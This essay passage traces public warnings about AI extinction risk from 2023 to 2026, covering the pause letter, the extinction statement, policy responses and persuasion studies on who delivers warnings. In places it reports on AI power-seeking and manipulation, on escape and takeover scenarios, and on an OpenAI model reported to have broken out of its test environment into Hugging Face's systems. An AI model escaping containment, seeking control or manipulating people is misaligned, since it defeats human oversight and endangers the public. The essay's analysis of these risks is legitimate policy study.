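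Governments did much more after the two statements than they had after Joy's essay. By the end of 2023, Britain had held an international summit and set up an institute to test AI models, and the American president had signed an executive order on AI. It is hard to know how much of this the statements caused, because ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, was alarming officials on its own.

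### Asking for six months

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, with outside auditors to check compliance. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI-made content, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

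The Future of Life Institute is a think tank that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found, according to Fortune (2023). Its staff wrote the letter calling for a pause after consulting Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute counted over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors who had signed within days. It also admitted that the letter had leaked early and that pranksters had added false names. The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

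The March letter's organisers cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as proof that scientists could stop and reassess, and in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Akhil, 2023) they recalled the Franck report and Szilard's petition. Their request resembled Berg's in that it was temporary and applied to the few laboratories able to train such large models. But the biologists who were making recombinant DNA had signed Berg's letter, whereas the March letter "did not have many signatures from the leading AI labs", as Roose reported when the second statement came out.

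It was also unclear exactly what the laboratories should stop doing, because nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute suggested measuring power by the amount of computation in a training run, but no outsider could check that figure in 2023. A laboratory that wanted to comply would have had to trust its rivals, much as Szilard's physicists had to trust Joliot-Curie.

In April Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was describing existing plans, and he criticised the letter. Google announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini. In July Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, with the organiser of the May statement as its safety adviser, according to TIME. The call for a pause got enormous attention and eminent researchers endorsed it, but no laboratory or government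 acted on it, so it counts as dismissed.

### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton, who did not sign the March letter, told the *New York Times* on 1 May 2023 that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had worked there since 2013 and had spent decades developing neural networks, the programs loosely modelled on the brain that underlie ChatGPT. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reports that Hinton regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he had not.

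Hinton was worried about fake images and text, about jobs, and about people using AI for bad ends. He also thought companies should not scale up their models until they understood whether they could control them. He said Google had acted responsibly, and its chief scientist thanked him and repeated that the company was committed to a "responsible approach".

In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown describes a conference two days later where Hinton explained his fear of losing control of AI. Hinton said that sooner or later somebody would let AI systems set their own subgoals, and such a system would quickly discover that more control helps with almost any other goal. A system much more intelligent than people could get that control by manipulating them.

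Geoffrey Hinton had no remedy to offer. He said it might be rational to stop developing AI, but that expecting this was "naive and unlikely" while companies and countries were competing. He wanted people to work together to find out whether a solution existed, and he hoped the competitors would cooperate because an AI takeover would be bad for everyone. Within a month of his departure from Google, hundreds of colleagues joined him in signing the May statement. It is difficult to say whether institutions heeded him because he had asked so little of them.

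### Why the May statement named no policy

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit directed by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, organised the statement published on 30 May. The statement is one 22-word sentence, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Over 350 people had signed by the first day, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*.

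Many people who signed the extinction statement were much closer to the technology than the March signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, executives from Microsoft, professors at Chinese universities, and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. It also notes that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or in person, and so avoided the false names that had embarrassed the March organisers. Fortune (2023) asked the environmentalist Bill McKibben whether he was drawing attention away from the climate. He replied that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time.

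The signatories asked for no law or pause because they could not have agreed on one. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, they did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like either. Hendrycks said that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains in its preamble that experts found it difficult to voice their fears about AI, and that it aimed to create common knowledge of how many shared them. A researcher who was privately worried could now see that Hinton and Altman were worried too, and that everybody else could see it.

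The May statement proposed no policy, which persuaded heads of AI companies who had not signed the March letter to sign it. It also gave critics no proposal to attack in place of the warning. Bill Joy's critics had rejected his call for relinquishment, which let them drop the subject. Leaving out policy also kept the statement to one sentence, short enough for politicians to read out in a speech.

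The drawback of the one-sentence statement was that it committed its signatories to nothing. Altman could sign it and train a larger model the next day without contradicting it, and politicians who quoted it could choose whatever response they already preferred. Berg's committee had kept its list of deferred experiments short to win support, but every biologist who read the list knew which experiments to put off.

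### The objection about present harms

Critics were complaining even before the May statement that talk of extinction distracts from harm already happening. After Hinton's interview, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute wrote that experts had been warning for years about dangers "real and here now", and objected to science fiction "dressed up as science".

A *Nature* editorial from June 2023, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", is the best-known version of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race to build it, which helps technology companies attract investment and resist regulation. They said it also lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, the director of the AI Now Institute,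 a New York group that studies the social consequences of AI, told them that letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American that company research on imaginary scenarios was misdirecting regulators, who should listen to peer-reviewed scholars and activists. The law professor Ryan Calo made the point about scarcity in Undark. People can in theory care about both kinds of risk, he wrote, but money and attention are finite, and the signatories had conceded as much by using the word "priority". (He also suspected them of marketing, a charge that depends on whom the warning served.)

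Many signatories cared about both extinction and present harms. Scott Niekum, a computer scientist who signed in May, brought up false arrests caused by facial recognition in Michigan Public's *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed*, and Hendrycks mentioned misinformation in his press release. Their concern answers an accusation of indifference, but it does not answer Calo's argument about budgets and agendas, because signatories' good intentions do not enlarge either.

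*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into three claims: hype about AI increased, extinction talk caused the increase, and the increase drew effort away from present harms. The second claim looks weak, since ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both investment in AI and fear of it. The third is also doubtful, because companies have shown strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

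### Who would do it, and how?

On the day of the statement, the philosopher Seth Lazar and two colleagues who work on AI published an objection, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023). They argued that a "rogue human" with an AI's help could do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much sooner. In their reading of history, the greatest danger from a technology has come from the people who control it and use it to gather wealth and power. Several of the people who control AI had just signed the statement, and the regulation they favoured would strengthen their position.

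Lazar and colleagues also argued that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads who signed should shut down their data centres and hand them over to governments. If the danger is some way off and depends on an unpredictable scientific advance, as they thought most signatories believed, then more urgent problems should come first. They wanted institutions that would reduce present risks and prepare for new ones, and they asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted such powerful systems built.

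The first half of the dilemma is not very damaging, because a company head can believe the danger is near and still think, as Amodei does, that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a rival. That position is consistent, though it may be self-serving. Hendrycks gave a fair answer to the second half in the press release when he pointed out that pandemics were not on the public's mind before COVID-19. Institutions take years to build, so a distant danger can still need early work. The argument about who controls AI is harder to answer, and the statement did not address it.

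Other critics wanted to know how extinction would happen. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, wrote in *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?* that a sentence bound to cause alarm should have been more specific. Calo saw "no obvious path" from programs that predict the next word to a machine that could form hostile intent or escape every effort to contain it.

Within weeks of the 22-word statement, its organisers supplied some of the missing detail. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) described four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, competitive races, accidents in organisations, and AI systems that escape control. Few people who heard the statement will have read the paper. In a later Scientific American article, researchers who had worked through particular scenarios concluded that an AI could in principle wipe out humanity, for instance by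 arranging the manufacture of a few hundred megatons of extremely powerful greenhouse gases. They also concluded that this could not happen by accident, and that the AI would have to acquire the aim of extinction and overcome immense practical obstacles.

The gap that Calo described has narrowed since 2023. An OpenAI model broke out of the test environment meant to contain it and reached Hugging Face's systems, though as far as anyone knows it had no plan to harm humanity. The breakout makes loss of control a more concrete danger than it was in 2023, but most of the steps that would lead to extinction remain as uncertain as before.

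### Price's reply to *Nature*

The philosopher Huw Price thought *Nature*'s editors had ignored an elementary rule of safety: the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it (*Big bang, low bar*, 2024). Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in every ten million flights, and Price treated that rate as a crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that might kill the whole species.

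Dismissing the risk of extinction therefore requires being almost certain that it won't happen, while taking it seriously requires showing only that it is not wildly improbable. Price doubted that a journal's editors could have assembled the expertise to be that certain when researchers like Russell disagreed with them. He called their dismissal "little short of reckless".

Price considered the objection that his rule would forbid nearly everything, because anyone can imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh a tiny probability. He replied that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. Such figures are informed guesses about machines nobody had built, as Price more or less admits, but they would have to be too high by a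 factor of many thousands to fall below his limit.

Price's rule, which sets a low bar for taking a risk seriously, is a good reply to the word "fearmongering", which *Nature* used. It is a weaker reply to the complaint about priorities, because a government can't use it to decide how to divide its staff between extinction risk and biased hiring software. On that question, Price says only that regulators should deal with both together.

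### Does talk of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested part of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology and registered their hypotheses in advance.

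Hoes and Gilardi divided participants at random into four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep them uniform, ChatGPT was used to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

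The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines compared with reading nothing. The adjusted *P* value indicates how easily chance could produce such a difference, after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
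| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

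Extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. They did not consistently make people less worried about anything else, and in February they slightly raised concern about immediate harm. In May, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which suggests distraction, but the difference just missed statistical significance. It did not recur in June with a larger American sample. In every group of the June experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

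This is good evidence against the idea that frightened readers forget about bias and job losses. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and governments. A front page has limited room, so a story on extinction may replace one on false arrests that might have worried readers. The experiments could not detect this effect because the control group read nothing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's findings weaken the simple version of the hypothesis, but that questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open.

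### Bletchley and the executive order

Politicians were already interested when the May statement appeared. That day, Lazar and colleagues noted that Downing Street and a White House strategy document had both mentioned extinction risk. In April, the British government had announced £100 million for an AI taskforce.

Political leaders then began quoting the statement. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address on 13 September 2023 and called for a global panel of experts, as The Peninsula (2023) reported. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, read it out in full on 26 October. Sunak (2023) argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that because many of the largest AI developers were giving such warnings themselves, leaders had "a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act".

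Sunak cited the insiders' warning as a reason to set up the world's first AI Safety Institute in Britain and to propose an international panel on the science of AI, inspired by the one on climate change. The institute would test new models for risks ranging from bias to loss of control, because companies should not be "marking their own homework". But he told the public that extinction was not a risk to be "losing sleep over right now". He also declined to "rush to regulate", arguing that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand.

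The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but did not mention extinction. Several companies agreed to let governments test models before release, and the participating countries backed a scientific report led by Bengio, who had signed both statements. The United States announced a safety institute of its own, and other countries, including Japan and Singapore, later did the same. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable.

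President Biden had signed his executive order on 30 October, two days before Bletchley. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to report them, and directed officials to develop guidance on watermarks. These measures closely resemble the less famous requests in the March letter. The letter may not have caused them, since experts had been discussing similar ideas for years, but the March signatories did get some of what they had asked for.

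### What survived 2025

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended its reporting requirements. Executive orders are a fragile kind of institutional action because the next president can undo them with only a signature.

In February France hosted the next summit. The British had called theirs a safety summit, but the French called this one the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment and the public benefits of AI. Vice-President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. About sixty countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain did not, and the British government complained, among other things, that the text dealt too little with national security.

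That same week, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. Critics of the 2023 statements could reasonably cite this as evidence that talk of extinction had distracted the institute from social harms, which Sunak had promised it would study alongside extreme ones. But the government gave national security as its reason, and extinction was not a prominent topic in early 2025. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

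The British institute was still testing the leading companies' models in December 2026, but the EU now has the strongest powers. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including loss of control, and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before either statement. Legislators added the rules on general-purpose models later and settled them in December 2023, when extinction was a familiar subject in Brussels, though they would probably have adopted similar rules anyway because of ChatGPT.

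The May statement therefore reached institutional action and, to a small extent, changed conduct, since companies now submit some models to government testers. It was heeded by the definition used here, but that verdict is generous. "Global priority" is so vague that almost any programme counts as progress, and no government spends on AI risk as it does on nuclear weapons. The March letter's requests reached different levels. The call for a pause got no further than endorsement, while some of the oversight proposals reached institutional action, which lasted fifteen months in America and has legal force in Europe.

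### A firmer demand in October 2025

Some of the same scientists made more specific proposals in September 2024. Hinton, Bengio, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and a dozen others called for national authorities to respond to AI incidents and, eventually, an international body to make states register dangerous models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reports in *AI could soon be beyond our control* that they also wanted developers to promise not to build systems that could copy themselves, seek power or deceive their makers.

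On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement almost as short as the May 2023 one, but its signatories demanded "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that can outsmart people. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported developing it. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that this was a call for a global ban and not another temporary pause. The Center for AI Safety described the new statement as building on its own from May 2023.

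SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported that more than 700 people had signed by the launch, including Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The organisers later counted over 134,000 signatures. Signature counts measure attention better than commitment. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy groups, concluded the following month that messages about extinction had not produced sustained public mobilisation.

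The demand also changed who was willing to sign. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the Future of Life Institute. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had all signed the sentence about extinction, did not. By December 2026 the October statement had won endorsements, but no government had adopted the ban and the leading companies were still training stronger models.

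## Does it matter who gives the warning?

A warning from a more famous person does not always get a stronger response from governments. Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, so he was more famous when he called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025 than when he signed the statement on AI extinction risk in May 2023. Governments did less in response to the call for a ban. He was also asking for much more, so his fame may still have helped.

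According to a social psychology textbook from Macmillan, a source's credibility combines expertise and trustworthiness. A speaker can have one without the other. A tobacco company's chemist, for example, may know more about cigarette smoke than anyone else but not be a trustworthy source on whether it is harmful. Insiders usually have the expertise, so doubts about them tend to concern their motives.

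### Oppenheimer and *Pravda* on atomic submarines

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale history students short articles on four disputed subjects, including whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. Some students read the submarine article with Robert Oppenheimer's name at the end, and others read the same text attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. Five days earlier, in what looked like an unrelated opinion survey, 94 per cent of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with about 1 per cent for *Pravda*.

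The students gave their opinions before reading, straight afterwards and four weeks later. Sixty-one of them attended all three sessions. The table shows the immediate net change, which is the percentage who moved towards the article's position minus the percentage who moved away.

| Subject | Credible source | Net change | Less credible source | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling antihistamines without a prescription | Medical journal | 22.6% | Mass-circulation picture magazine | 13.3% |
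| Atomic submarines | Oppenheimer | 36.0% | *Pravda* | 0.0% |
| Blame for the steel shortage | Bulletin of a planning board | 22.9% | Anti-labour columnist | −3.8% |
| Future of cinemas | *Fortune* | 12.9% | Film-gossip columnist | 16.7% |
| All four subjects | | 23.0% | | 6.6% |

The students learned the facts equally well from either kind of source, answering slightly over 80 per cent of the quiz questions correctly in both cases, but those who read the article attributed to *Pravda* did not believe it.

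Four weeks later, the net effect of the credible sources had fallen from 23 per cent to about 12, while that of the less credible sources had risen from under 7 to 14. Hovland and Weiss suggested that this "sleeper effect" occurs because people gradually stop connecting what they read with who wrote it, so their reason for rejecting it fades faster than the content does.

If this holds for warnings, the speaker should matter most when the audience decides quickly. James Byrnes turned Szilard down during a single meeting with him, whereas the public has had years to form opinions on AI. But Hovland and Weiss had chosen sources that could plausibly have taken either side. They expected no sleeper effect when people cannot think of an issue without remembering who holds which position, and people may now link Hinton that closely with the fear of extinction.

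The experiment also leaves open whether Oppenheimer's name helped or *Pravda*'s name hurt, because no group read an unsigned article. Hovland and Weiss suspected that most of the difference came from people rejecting the distrusted sources. If so, an insider gains more from avoiding distrust than from becoming eminent. Nor can the submarine result separate expertise from trustworthiness, since Oppenheimer had the advantage in both. (The gossip columnist may have beaten *Fortune* on cinemas because she knew the film business, but with about thirty readers for each, the difference could easily be chance.)

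### The criminal who wanted tougher courts

An audience that doubts a speaker's motives can consider what the speaker stands to gain. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested this in 1966 with a speaker whom nobody had reason to trust. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* recounts that a criminal was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement. Speaking against his own interest made up for his complete lack of prestige, and Aronson later wrote that the same criminal failed to persuade people when he argued for leniency.

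This suggests that an AI executive who says the company's product might kill everyone should be unusually convincing. But the executive's interest is not as obvious as the criminal's was. Some listeners think such a warning damages the company, while others think it advertises how powerful the product is and so give the executive no credit for candour. Berg's case was simpler, because he had dropped an experiment of his own, which nobody could mistake for advertising.

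How much the speaker matters also depends on how much the audience cares about the subject. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had people read a message containing either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable speaker. Some readers expected to discuss the topic later, which gave them a reason to think about it. Those readers changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the speaker's likability made no difference to them. Readers with less at stake went by how likable the speaker was.

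Officials who have to make a decision should resemble Chaiken's involved readers, and newspaper readers should resemble her uninvolved ones. Byrnes fits this pattern only partly, because both strategy and Szilard's manner influenced him. Vannevar Bush fits better, because the figures in the British report influenced him more than any physicist's reputation had.

Prestige can even be a handicap. Dholakia and Sternthal (1977), in *Highly Credible Sources*, found that a less credible source won more favourable attitudes when people inferred their own views from what they had just done. One explanation, from self-perception theory, is that somebody who signs a petition for a stranger has to conclude that they agree with it, whereas somebody who signs because a Nobel laureate asked can attribute the signature to the laureate's influence. High credibility did no harm when people lacked this cue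 from their own behaviour. Still, the finding is a reason to wonder how committed the later signatories of a celebrity-led open letter are.

### Messengers in studies of AI

There is little direct evidence on AI. The most useful experiment would give people the same extinction warning but randomly attribute it to a scientist, a chief executive, a former employee or an official. The closest existing study is about electricity and carbon emissions.

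In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Four groups read a message that described AI's effect on the environment as positive or negative and was attributed to a scientist or a journalist. The fifth group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100, and the fifth group's average rating was 8.5.

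Negative messages lowered that rating by 30 points when they came from a journalist and by 28 when they came from a scientist. Positive messages raised it by about 20 points from either. The messenger made a significant difference to only one of the outcomes that Brodeur and colleagues measured, the preference for AI-enabled refrigerators, and with so many comparisons that result could well be due to chance. They also cite an earlier study of household heating choices, in which four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness were equally effective, while the framing of the message had a substantial effect.

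The contrast between the messengers was weak, though. The journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions rested on scientific authority. Neither messenger had an obvious stake in the answer, and this is the main way an AI executive or a former employee would differ from them. The experiment is good evidence that it matters little who passes on a scientific finding, but much weaker evidence about whether people believe an insider.

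*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which each AI expert read one randomly chosen passage. The passages included an argument by Stuart Russell, Joy's essay and a neutral news article. But each author made a different argument, so even a large difference in reactions would not show that the author's reputation mattered.

The only test with real insiders comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers four sessions that the opinion-research firm held in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women. In July the firm told participants to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the three names with the story of the OpenAI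 model that had hacked Hugging Face, and the new script worked much better. The firm also changed other parts of the script, and it was looking for a message that would win support for regulation, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 per cent had a lot. Yet 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Many people evidently share these leaders' stated fear without trusting them. They may have picked it up from news about the hacking, from films or from other researchers.

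AI scientists have a milder version of the same problem. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025 and found that they trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general. According to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*, the main reason was a belief that AI research has dangerous unintended consequences. This distrust should hurt researchers who reassure the public more than those who warn it, because a warning agrees with what the public already suspects.

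### When the experts disagree in public

Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement, but LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly ridiculed the fear behind it. Politicians who wanted to defer to the experts in 2023 therefore had to choose which ones to believe.

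The evidence on how much this weakens a warning is mixed. AI Impacts showed about 570 people arguments about AI risk, according to a short account in PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. Without counterarguments, people's estimates of the risk rose by an average of only 1.3 per cent. When counterarguments appeared alongside, the effect reversed, and more people lowered their estimate than raised it. The way people entered their answers (in a text box, with a slider or with buttons) also made a significant difference.

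For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20 per cent lowered their estimate and none raised it. The median estimate afterwards was 70 per cent, which reflects who chooses to attend such an event. Still, the difference between newcomers and experts suggests that a warner's peers are the hardest audience to persuade with a single talk.

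Neither study compared the same warning with and without a dissenting expert, so neither measures how much LeCun's dissent weakened the warning he disputed. The historical cases suggest that dissent matters most when it helps officials justify a decision they already favour. In 1945 the government could cite its own Nobel laureates against the Franck group. Berg also faced dissenters, including James Watson, but no official was looking for a reason to overrule the majority.

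### Fame, expertise, control and cost

A warner can have "standing" in at least four ways: by being famous, by being an expert in the exact field, by controlling the work in question, or by visibly suffering for speaking out. The table sorts the main cases by these measures, and its entries are rough judgements.

| Warning | Fame | Expertise in the exact field | Control over the work | Visible cost | Result |
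|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard, secrecy in 1939 | Low | High | His own papers only | Delayed credit for a discovery | Silence for some weeks |
| Szilard, use of the bomb in 1945 | Low | High in physics, low in diplomacy | None | Suspicion and surveillance | Dismissed |
| Berg, 1974 | High only among biologists | High | High, through the signatories | His own experiment | Researchers stopped |
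| Joy, 2000 | High in computing | Low | None | Little | Proposal dismissed |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Very high | Mixed | Little | Little | Pause dismissed |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Very high | High | High, through company heads | Little, except for Hinton | Institutes and summits |

Fame is a poor predictor of these results. Berg was little known to the public in 1974, six years before his Nobel Prize, yet he got the fullest compliance of anyone discussed here. Musk and Steve Wozniak signed the March letter, but no laboratory paused. Einstein's and Bohr's prestige got them a hearing from heads of government and little more. Fame helps people get attention, through meetings and headlines, but seems to do little beyond that.

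Expertise helps a warning somewhat, but it has to match the claim. Joy's lack of expertise gave Max More an excuse to call him ignorant, though Ray Kurzweil, who knew the field, accepted his account of the danger. Szilard was as expert as anyone on chain reactions, but by 1945 he was giving advice about Stalin, which required different expertise. AI researchers face a similar difficulty, since predicting whether a neural network could destroy humanity takes more than knowing how to train one.

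Of the factors in the table, the warner's control over the work best matches which warnings were heeded. Berg and his co-signatories could stop the experiments by not doing them, while Joy had no laboratory to close. The May 2023 statement fits this pattern less well, because the heads of the leading companies had more control than any other warners and used it least. They had not promised to do anything, so control may have made a difference for Berg only because he and his colleagues had first committed to stopping. Six warnings are also far too few to separate the effect of a warner's standing from the effect of what the warner asked for.

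Almost nobody in the table visibly gave something up to give a warning, so a later case is more informative. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher little known outside the industry, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, gave up equity and said that the leading companies were gambling with everyone's lives. Two days later, LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relayed a report that three senators were working on a bipartisan AI safety bill, motivated largely by the resignation. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the Hugging Face incident had already alarmed Congress. Even so, no comparable report links a bill to Joy's essay, although Joy was far better known than Coxon.

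### Staying or leaving

Many insiders who still worked at AI companies publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at over 10 per cent and wrote that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. The news site Zeteo collected these posts in *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) and asked, "what took you all so long?" It asked Hubinger whether making that plan was not his job. His colleague Drake Thomas wrote that he would burn his equity for a 1 per cent better chance of survival, and Zeteo asked whether he would still do so once Anthropic's shares were on sale.

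These are fair questions, but people who stay can reasonably answer that if everyone who was worried left, only the unworried would be building the models. That argument is uncomfortably close to the excuse Hinton said he had consoled himself with, that somebody else would have done the work anyway. It also depends on whether those who stay have any influence. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that the laboratories celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in 2024, had found it increasingly hard to shape the technology's direction from inside.

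An insider who resigns avoids the charge of hypocrisy but faces other problems. The employer can say that the critic has a grudge, or that the criticism is out of date because a former employee no longer sees the newest models. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. He recalled that security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He agreed to tell colleagues that he was leaving for personal reasons, so his departure could not serve as a warning.

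An employer can also dispute the warner's account of why they left. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections played no part. She denies the discrimination. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, so many will discount what she said about the product.

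Coxon largely escaped this, probably because people who had stayed vouched for him. Hubinger did so within an hour and a half, in a post that reached 40 million views. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported support from Paul Christiano, who had written an influential AI safety paper with Amodei in 2016. Coxon had shown that he was sincere, and colleagues who still worked on the models could confirm that his information was current, which together were more convincing than either would have been alone.

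### Non-disparagement terms and the right to warn

Until May 2024, employees who left OpenAI could lose money if they refused to sign a lifelong agreement never to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused, risking nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues note that the law offered him little protection. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the terms.

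The following month Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
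- not to retaliate against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

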